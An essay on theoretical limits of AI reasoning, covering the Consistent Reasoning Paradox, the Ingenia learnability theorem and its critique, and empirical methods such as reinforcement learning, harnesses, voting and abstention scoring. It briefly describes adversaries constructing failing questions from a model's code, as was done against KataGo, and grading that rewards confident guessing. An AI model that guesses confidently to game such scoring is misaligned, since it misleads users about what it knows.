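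The faster treatment should deliver the whole dose. With rates of 1/10 and 1/2, the first treatment alone takes 10 seconds and the second alone takes 2, so the answer is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2. If both rates are 1/2, any split that adds up to 2 seconds is right. But if the first rate is even slightly above 1/2 and the second is exactly 1/2, the only right answer is to use the first treatment alone for just under 2 seconds. A tiny change in the rates can therefore switch the whole dose from one treatment to the other. Bastounis and colleagues accept any answer within 0.1 of a right one, but this jump is far larger than that.

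Comparing two rates is easy when they are written as 1/10 and 1/2, but difficult when the question describes them indirectly. In 1936 Turing defined a computable number as one that a program can calculate to any precision. In the theorem, each rate is given as the text of a program that takes a whole number n and returns a fraction within 2^−n of the rate. Many programs describe the same number. One program for 1 might always return 1, while another returns 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on as n increases. Two questions are equivalent if their programs describe the same rates. A consistent reasoner, in the paper's sense, always answers, and if it is right on one question, it is right on every equivalent one.

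The obvious method is to run the two programs at higher and higher precision. At n = 4, each reported rate is within 1/16 of the true one. If the true rates are 1/10 and 1/2, the reported rates differ by at least 0.275. Errors can account for at most 0.125 of that, so the second treatment must be faster. But if the true rates are equal, no level of precision is enough to show it, and the method has to either run forever or stop and guess. A guess that the rates are equal could be wrong, because slightly different rates can look the same at that precision.

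A cleverer method might read the text of the programs instead of just running them. Bastounis and colleagues had to rule this out as well, which made their theorem harder to prove. They consider collections of problems that contain one exact tie and endless near-ties in both directions, and they prove five results, which they call the *Consistent Reasoning Paradox*:

1. If someone picks one wording of each problem, there is a program that answers all of those wordings correctly. It never gives a wrong answer to any other wording, though it may give no answer.
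2. Any program that answers every wording gets infinitely many of them wrong.
3. No checking program that always reaches a verdict can always tell whether such an answer is right, even with a right answer to compare it with. Random choices do not help.
4. For some selection of wordings, a program answers all of them correctly, but there is one for which nobody can prove that its answer is right.
5. A program that may say "I don't know" can accept every wording, never give a wrong answer, and prove every answer that it does give.

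### A question made from the program's own code

Any program G that always answers must get some question wrong, because someone can write a question for G in which the two rate programs depend on G's own answer. When asked for precision n, the rate programs run G on this same question for n steps. (The question can refer to itself because a program can contain instructions for reproducing its own text.) If G has not answered within n steps, both programs return 1/2. If G answered at step t and gave more time to the second treatment, they return 1/2 + 2^−t for the first rate and 1/2 for the second. If G answered at step t in any other way, they return 1/2 for the first rate and 1/2 + 2^−t for the second.

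Suppose G answers after 40 steps that x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2. The first rate is then 1/2 + 2^−40, so the first treatment is slightly faster and G should have chosen it. If G had chosen the first treatment or an even split, the second rate would have been higher, and G would still have been wrong. The rate programs also kept to the rules, because up to step 39 they returned 1/2 for a rate that turned out to be 2^−40 higher, which is within the permitted error.

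More computing time does not help G, because the difference between the rates depends on when G answers. If G ran forever, the rates would be equal and any answer would be right, but G would never give one. Bastounis and colleagues' proof uses a family of such descriptions, one for every possible program, so every G fails on at least one question.

The failing question must include G's code. The rest of the question takes at most about 3,300 characters in MATLAB. Changing the size of the problem produces more failing questions, and 12 extra characters are enough to produce a trillion.

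The program in the first result avoids these errors by storing a right answer for the chosen wording of the exact tie. For every other wording, it raises the precision and answers only when one rate is clearly higher, so it runs forever on other wordings of the tie. The contrast between the first two results is less paradoxical than it sounds, because the successful program needs a stored answer for only one wording, and its designer supplied that answer.

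Turing's work already implied that a chatbot that answers every question must make mistakes, because someone could ask it whether programs will finish running, and he proved that no machine can always answer that correctly. Bastounis and colleagues stress that their problems are strictly easier than this one. They are also easier than recognising when two descriptions refer to the same number. For instance, if the number of polar bears in the Sahara is zero times a₁, one can answer zero without working out a₁.

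### Why a checker doesn't help

A right answer is not enough to check another answer. Suppose G recommends the second treatment alone, and a reliable source reports that using the first alone for 2 seconds is right. If the first treatment is slightly faster, G is wrong, but if the rates are equal, both answers are right. The reported answer fits both cases, so the checker still has to find out whether the rates are exactly equal.

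A checker cannot solve the problem by tossing coins either. Suppose a random checker had a better than even chance of reaching the right verdict on every question. An ordinary program could run it with every possible sequence of one toss, then two tosses, then three, and so on, until more than half of the sequences of some length led to the same verdict, for example five of the eight sequences of three tosses. That verdict would have to be right, because the wrong one has a probability below one half. The ordinary program would then be a perfect checker, which is impossible.

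Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a machine with human-level general intelligence could not be "almost sure" of its answers. It would either know that it was right or do no better than a coin toss. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which rules out only a checker that beats a coin toss on *every* question. A checker could still be right on 99.9% of the questions people ask, and its users could then reasonably be 99.9% sure of its verdict on a typical question.

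The result about explanations rests on a similar construction. In the paper, a logically correct explanation is a proof from the standard axioms of mathematics. To construct a question with no such explanation, one can write rate programs that search all possible proofs for one showing that a particular answer to that same question is right. If they find one, they change the rates slightly to make that answer wrong. If the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds, so the rates stay equal and every 2-second split is right. However, nobody can prove from the axioms that any particular split is right. This limit applies equally to human mathematicians who use the same axioms.

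### How "I don't know" escapes the result

The program in the fifth result has a time limit. It compares the rates at increasing precision, and if the difference becomes too large for errors to explain, it outputs "I know" and gives the answer with a proof. If the time runs out first, it outputs "I don't know". For rates that differ by 2^−40, a precision of n = 43 is always enough. A long enough time limit lets the program distinguish any two unequal rates, but if the rates are exactly equal, it outputs "I don't know" whatever the limit.

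This defeats the self-referring question, because the rate programs work only by contradicting an answer. If the program gives up, they leave the rates equal. If it answers, it has already found a difference that settles which treatment is faster, and the rate programs cannot reverse that difference without breaking their precision rule.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that the time limit is necessary. Without one, a program could not answer every question with unequal rates and say "I don't know" to the rest, because it would have to recognise exact ties, which is impossible. More generally, a program with a time limit can be trustworthy on a set of questions if it can eventually confirm which ones it is able to answer, and it never has to confirm that it cannot answer a question. People often work this way too, trying a problem for a while and then giving up.

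The paper's claim that a trustworthy system must be able to say "I don't know" is well supported for questions of this kind. This program answers only when it has a proof, a guarantee that training a language model to abstain more often would not give. As a result, the program declines to answer exact ties, even though any 2-second split would do.

Another way to solve the dose problem is to judge the answer by its consequences. In the example above, G's wrong answer took 2 seconds and the right one would have taken 2 − 2^−38 seconds, a difference of about four trillionths of a second. If the question asked only for a dose very close to 1 and a total time within a tenth of a second of the minimum, a program could always answer by calculating the rates precisely enough and choosing whichever treatment looked faster. The errors are unavoidable only when answers are judged by the schedules themselves,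 as they are in the theorem, regardless of how little the schedules differ in total time. This solution doesn't work for some questions, such as a yes-or-no question about whether one rate is higher, but it would usually work for a doctor's question.

### Is this a limit on human-like intelligence?

Bastounis and colleagues connect the theorem to human-like intelligence through the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. People give the same answer when someone rewords a simple question, such as who is taller if Lisa is 179 cm and John is 178 cm. The researchers infer that a machine must also reason consistently to pass the test.

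This inference is weak. People do not reason consistently in the theorem's strict sense, as their results on Wason's card task show, so a machine that imitated them well would have to be inconsistent in similar ways. Turing himself expected a machine playing the game to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes so that its accuracy would not give it away. Bastounis and colleagues reply that the judge could tell both players to reason consistently, and the machine would then have to try. But a person given the same instruction could also try and fail.

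The theorem does not depend on this inference. Its second result applies to *every* program that always answers, whether or not it resembles a person or reasons consistently. Ordinary optimisation software would have the same limit if it accepted rates in the form of programs. The errors come from accepting every possible description and always answering. The comparison with human intelligence is an interpretation of the theorem. People avoid part of the problem by sometimes declining to answer.

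### Do ordinary questions look like this?

Someone who asks about treatment times will normally write the rates as numbers, and a simple program can compare two written fractions perfectly. The theorem therefore cannot explain why language models sometimes fail when testers change the names or numbers in a school problem, since those problems have none of the hidden near-ties it requires.

The failing questions are also much longer than ordinary ones. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes, and a question that included its code would be far longer than any current model can accept. Bastounis and colleagues answer that the question need only include the part of the code that handles basic arithmetic, which they expect to be small. That may be true of conventional software, but a language model has no obvious separate part for arithmetic. They also expect such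 a machine to fail on much shorter questions, which is plausible but does not follow from their bound on length.

A program that only has to accept questions up to a fixed length could in principle store a right answer to each, because there are finitely many of them. According to the argument, a human-level machine could not have such a limit. A person at a screen who was asked for the last digit of 000…01 could scroll to the end and answer correctly however long the string was. But this question requires almost no memory, so it does not show that people can answer arbitrarily long questions of other kinds. A person given a dose problem with 2 terabytes of code would sensibly say "I don't know".

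The paper also gives examples in which ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced solve one version of the dose problem and fail another. Neither model could reliably check a different suggested answer. These errors come from 2024 models on questions short enough to fit in a chat window. The theorem does not imply that a model will fail any particular short question, so a newer model could answer all of these correctly without contradicting the theorem.

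The theorem shows that the system errs infinitely often, but it does not establish the error rate, which can still be very low. For example, a program that errs only on powers of ten makes infinitely many errors, but only seven among the first million whole numbers. Similarly, a system could fail on infinitely many dose questions and still make no errors on the ones its users ask.

An opponent with access to a program's code could use the construction to produce a failing question on demand, much as adversaries steered KataGo into positions it misjudged. But KataGo lost whole games from those positions, whereas a wrong choice in a near-tie in the dose problem would barely harm the patient. The attack would matter more if another system relied on the exact choice between the two treatments.

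### Learning to behave like a person

A separate theorem concerns how hard it would be to produce a human-like system in the first place. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to create one by machine learning under idealised conditions. She can draw examples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. Her task, which they call *AI-by-Learning*, is to find a program no longer than some fixed length that satisfies

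chance of appropriate behaviour ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |B_s| is the number that are appropriate in situation s, and n is the size of the description of the situation. The first term on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If two of ten possible behaviours are appropriate, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The program has to do better by ε(n), which can be very small and may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The learning method does not have to find such a program every time, but its chance of doing so also cannot shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

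Van Rooij and colleagues' Ingenia theorem states that this task is intractable. If a widely believed conjecture about hard problems is true, the time needed would grow too quickly for any method to handle large situations. They conclude that creating human-like intelligence by learning from human data is also intractable.

The proof starts from *Perfect-vs-Chance*, a problem that other research had shown to be intractable. Each example in this problem pairs a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to decide which. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would make this easy. One could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run the method, and test the resulting program on new examples. If the program beat guessing, the first case would be true, and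 if repeated attempts failed, the second almost certainly would be. If the conjecture holds, no fast method exists for Perfect-vs-Chance, so none exists for AI-by-Learning either.

### The missing assumption about people

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy rejects the conclusion in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), pointing out that D changes meaning during the argument. At first it is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a fast program can draw samples. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from *all* such distributions, which is a well-known kind of result, but not that human behaviour is one of those that are hard to learn from.

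Guerzhoy shows the flaw by applying the same reasoning to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing situations with pictures and behaviours with labels leaves the mathematics unchanged, so the argument would also imply that learning to classify these pictures is intractable, yet neural networks have done it successfully since 2012. The argument would apply equally to the trivial task of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

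Van Rooij and colleagues do restrict D to distributions from which a fast program can draw samples. Guerzhoy notes that they consider this restriction significant, but replies that it still allows many distributions that look nothing like human behaviour. In some of them, a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable generates the "behaviour". Real behaviour is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves would follow the rules of chess, and pictures of natural scenes have patterns that random pixels lack.

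One possible repair to the argument relies on people's ability to carry out algorithms. If some human behaviour consists of executing arbitrary algorithms, a learner might have to cope with the hardest cases after all. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is small. They would usually need pen and paper, and including those written steps in the data could make the learning problem easier. Leaving the steps out could make the problem impossible for an uninteresting reason, as when a learner has to predict a coded message without the secret key.

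Inductive bias is another obstacle to repairing the proof. No learning method is best on every problem, but convolutional networks learned to classify photographs partly because their design suits natural images. Nobody knows whether some design would suit human behaviour equally well, and the theorem doesn't rule one out. Guerzhoy presents this as a problem that a corrected proof would have to address, not as a separate mistake in the original.

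Van Rooij and colleagues also call their result a lower bound, arguing that real engineers face more complications than Dr Ingenia does. But her task is easier than a real engineer's only in some respects. The proof requires her method to work on any distribution in the class, which may make her task much harder than learning from people.

Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the claim to have *proved* that human-like AI is out of reach, though he accepts that he has not proved the opposite. Although no finite set of successes can refute a theorem about what happens as situations grow without limit, existing systems give some reason to think that human behaviour is not among the hardest cases. AI-by-Learning requires only a slight improvement on guessing. Language models predict the next word in human writing far better than guessing would, and Centaur did the same for people's choices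 in many experiments.

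## Methods that reduce the failures

Engineers can make wrong answers much rarer by training a model further, dividing a long task into short ones, taking a vote on each step, or rewarding the model for answering "I don't know". A program that answers every question must still get some of them wrong.

### Reinforcement learning and the original model

Reinforcement learning makes a model's successful attempts more probable. This clearly raises accuracy on single attempts, but researchers disagree about whether it lets a model solve problems it could not solve before.

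In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the original models, giving both many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the original models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

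Suppose, for example, that the original model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@128 is 99.9%. If training raises the chance to 90% on 60 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40, pass@1 rises to 54% but pass@128 falls to 60%.

Reinforcement learning has few successes to reinforce on problems that a model rarely solves. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, all eight attempts at a problem fail about two-thirds of the time. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the model's behavior. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the original model solves only occasionally.

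A model given hundreds of attempts might also reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest GSM8K problems that the original model had solved. They found at least one valid chain for 24 of the 25. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. By contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions beat its original at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result, but the pattern still appears in newer work. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

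Some of the gain on single attempts comes from finishing within the token limit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with the reasoning models they started from, on physics and mathematics. With tight limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from changes in how often the model finished. When the original model had enough room, most of the gain came from being right more often on problems it could already solve. Problems that the original finished but got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, about five held up on closer inspection. But the original models had already learned from stronger models, so they may have had less to gain.

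A few word choices can account for much of the improvement from training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a small original model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. Replacing about 4% of the tokens raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the original model start with "Alright" alone raised its accuracy to 13.2%.

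The change is larger than 4%, because each borrowed token affects everything written after it, and the mixed solutions were almost twice as long as the original model's. Still, the result fits Zhu and colleagues' evidence that a chain of thought often fails at a few risky decisions. The mixture also kept more variety than the trained model. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with the trained model's 61.4%. The mixture has to run both models for every token, so it is more useful for research than for everyday use.

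### Practice at combining skills

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on individual functions that transform strings, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined them. The model learned new combinations, and this ability carried over to a different task for which it had learned only the individual skills. Next-token training on the same data produced neither result.

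*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar gain on ordinary mathematics. Its training problems joined two questions, so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. On problems that joined three questions, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after this training, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on single questions. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%.

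*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts helped only if the model's earlier training had included some two-part examples. Without them, the model did not improve, even though it had all the individual skills. A likely reason is that it almost never solved a combined problem, so there were almost no successes to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues' model may have been able to combine functions occasionally from the start, which might explain the different result, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

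In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2026), He, Li and colleagues compared practice on separate skills with practice on combinations of them. The tasks involved standard ways of storing data, such as lists. A single-operation task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The researchers trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on single operations and another on combined tasks, for the same number of training steps.

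Training on single operations often improved performance on those operations but helped little with combined tasks. Training on combined tasks improved performance on them and mostly preserved or improved performance on single operations. The same asymmetry appeared in two more models when insertions and deletions alternated, and in a small experiment on calling software tools. Combined examples contain more operations, so some of the advantage might have come from extra practice. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because on tasks that require merging separate branches of a calculation, every version was almost perfect at single operations, yet the version trained only on single operations fell to nearly zero on larger combined tasks.

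The team explains the asymmetry with a bound:

chance of failing a combined task ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on the single operations used in training. For each situation that can arise in the combined task, one divides the average number of times it arises per task by its share of the training examples. C is the largest of these ratios, and it is never less than the number of steps. For ten steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound on the failure rate is therefore at least 10%. If some situation arises once in half of the tasks but made up only 0.1% of the training examples, C is at least 500, and at the same error rate the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 100%.

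The reverse inference is easier. If a mistake on the first step always ruins the answer, a model that solves 95% of combined tasks can get at most 5% of first steps wrong.

Training on combinations also has limits. When the model was trained on problems of size 5 to 10 and tested on sizes up to 30, its accuracy on the branching tasks fell sharply as size increased. Its accuracy improved only modestly on tasks that needed a skill missing from the training. As with meta-learning for compositionality, the model got better mainly at what it had practised.

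The two sides of the dispute are closer than they seem. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of five steps right. It solves the whole problem about 3% of the time, so at least one of 128 attempts would almost certainly succeed. If training raises the chance to 95% per step, the model solves the problem 77% of the time. The model already had this ability by Yue and colleagues' measure, but the ability is practically new to someone who needs the answer on the first attempt.

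### Keeping each request familiar

A harness can change a model's input without retraining the model. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) studied harnesses that divide an unfamiliar task into requests a model can already handle. They call such a request *locally in-distribution*, meaning that it is familiar enough for the model to answer reliably, even if the model did not train on that exact request. This definition is nearly circular, because the main evidence that a request is familiar is that the model answers it correctly.

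The main example is the *Recursive Language Model*, or RLM. The harness stores a long text as a variable in a Python program, so the main model never has to read all of it. The main model looks at a few samples and writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends each piece to a separate call of the model, and combines the answers. To count how many of 10,000 questions are about places, for example, it could have each call label 100 questions and then add up the results in Python. For 80,000 questions, the same program makes eight times as many calls.

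The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, an open model from 2025, on short versions of six tasks. They then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. The largest increase was from texts of at most 64,000 tokens to texts of 2 to 4 million tokens.

Without a harness, the model often scored higher on the short training tasks than it did with one, but less of its improvement carried over to the long tasks. In the RLM harness, its scores on the long tasks rose roughly in step with its training scores. The RLM's advantage sometimes depended on the prompt. When the researchers removed a passage of advice about delegating work, the RLM learned a method for the longest task that did not carry over.

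Two other harnesses worked on only some of the tasks. One let the model write code but not call other copies of itself. It did well when a program could solve the whole problem, such as following connections through a graph, but struggled when the model had to judge the meaning of many separate items. The other, Pi, let the model delegate to other copies of itself, but not from within a program. With Pi, the model learned habits that worked only on short inputs, such as reading a fixed part of the data or writing out long lists by hand.

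The researchers also tried eight harder task sets that did not closely resemble the training tasks. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-30B and a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B.

| Set-up | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| RLM without further training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| RLM after training on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| RLM after training on imitation tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |

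The harness made the weaker model worse before training, and training on short tasks only brought it back to about where it had started. A model has to be good at dividing up work before it can benefit from doing so. The stronger model gained a lot without training, but part of that gain came from a set of documents totalling about 456 million tokens, on which the model scored zero without the harness. Excluding that set reduces the untrained harness's lead from about 16 points to 9.

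Claude Opus 5.5 was used to generate the imitation tasks from separate examples of each target task. The imitations were easier but had the same kind of solution. The stronger model's average reached 58.5 when it was trained on worked solutions to these tasks instead of by reinforcement learning. This is a practical way to produce training data, but someone must know in advance what kinds of task the model will face, so the result is weaker evidence of generalisation than the tests on longer inputs.

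Even this trained model had trouble when several tasks came one after another. The researchers picked 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time and gave it four in a row, with two attempts at each. If each task had been as easy as before, it would have finished all four at least 90% of the time, but it did so only 55.2% of the time. Further training taught it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness, which raised the figure to 77.5%. Suggesting this in the prompt instead lowered the figure to 47.2%.

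### A million moves with voting

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that divides a task into the smallest possible requests. MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The reasoning models in Apple's experiments had failed at around eight disks.

MAKER uses a separate call for every move. Each call receives only the information needed for that move, so a long record of earlier moves cannot distract the model. The system also discards responses with warning signs, such as a badly formatted answer, because a model that gets the format wrong may have made other mistakes. It keeps requesting answers for each move until one leads every other answer by k votes.

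Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p ÷ (1 − p))^k times as probable as the second. This is true of every such pair, so

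chance that the right answer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

At 99% per vote, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99^k to 1. The table applies this to all 1,048,575 moves.

| Lead required | Expected number of wrong moves | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead from 3 votes to 4 increases the average number of votes per move from about 3.1 to about 4.1, so a third more computation makes errors about 99 times rarer. A less accurate model can also work. If it is right on 90% of its votes, a lead of 7 leaves about 0.2 expected errors. Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without extended reasoning were good enough.

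The calculation assumes that votes on the same move are independent and that p is the same for every move. Voting removes scattered errors but reinforces systematic ones. If the model chose the wrong move 60% of the time in one position, a lead of 4 would pick the right move only about 16% of the time, and a longer lead would lower that chance further. The right answer has to be more probable than any wrong one at *every* step, which is a demanding condition over a million steps.

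MAKER also needs someone to specify the steps in advance. Meyerson and colleagues chose the Tower of Hanoi to test execution, and they acknowledge that an ordinary program can carry out its well-known solution perfectly. Their result shows that compounding errors need not prevent a model from carrying out a very long plan. MAKER does not help with puzzles such as River Crossing, where the difficulty is finding the plan. Many practical tasks also lack an obvious division into small steps, or allow several good answers at each step, which makes votes harder to count.

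### Scoring "I don't know"

When a model cannot find the answer, the best response may be to say so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Reinforcement learning creates the same incentive during training if it rewards only right answers.

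They proposed stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and scoring answers as follows:

- a right answer earns 1 point
- "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points

With a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses 3 points. At 80% confidence, a model's expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. The break-even confidence always equals the threshold, t. A test for a brainstorming tool could use a low threshold, and a test for medical advice could use a high one.

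The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on the other 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead. With a confidence threshold of 50%, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention scores zero, so o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

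Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, used a similar penalty in its AA-Omniscience test of November 2025. Only three of the models it tested at the time scored above zero, so the rest gave more wrong answers than right ones. Newer models have since replaced those. Both tests mainly measure factual knowledge, so they provide little evidence of whether models can detect errors in their own reasoning.

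A scoring rule helps only if a model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. GPT-5 got the car-wash question right in 30% of attempts, so a model whose confidence matched that rate would have abstained at a threshold of 50%. But a model that confidently applies the rule that short distances should be walked will answer anyway and lose points. Unlike the dose program, a model rarely has a proof to rely on.
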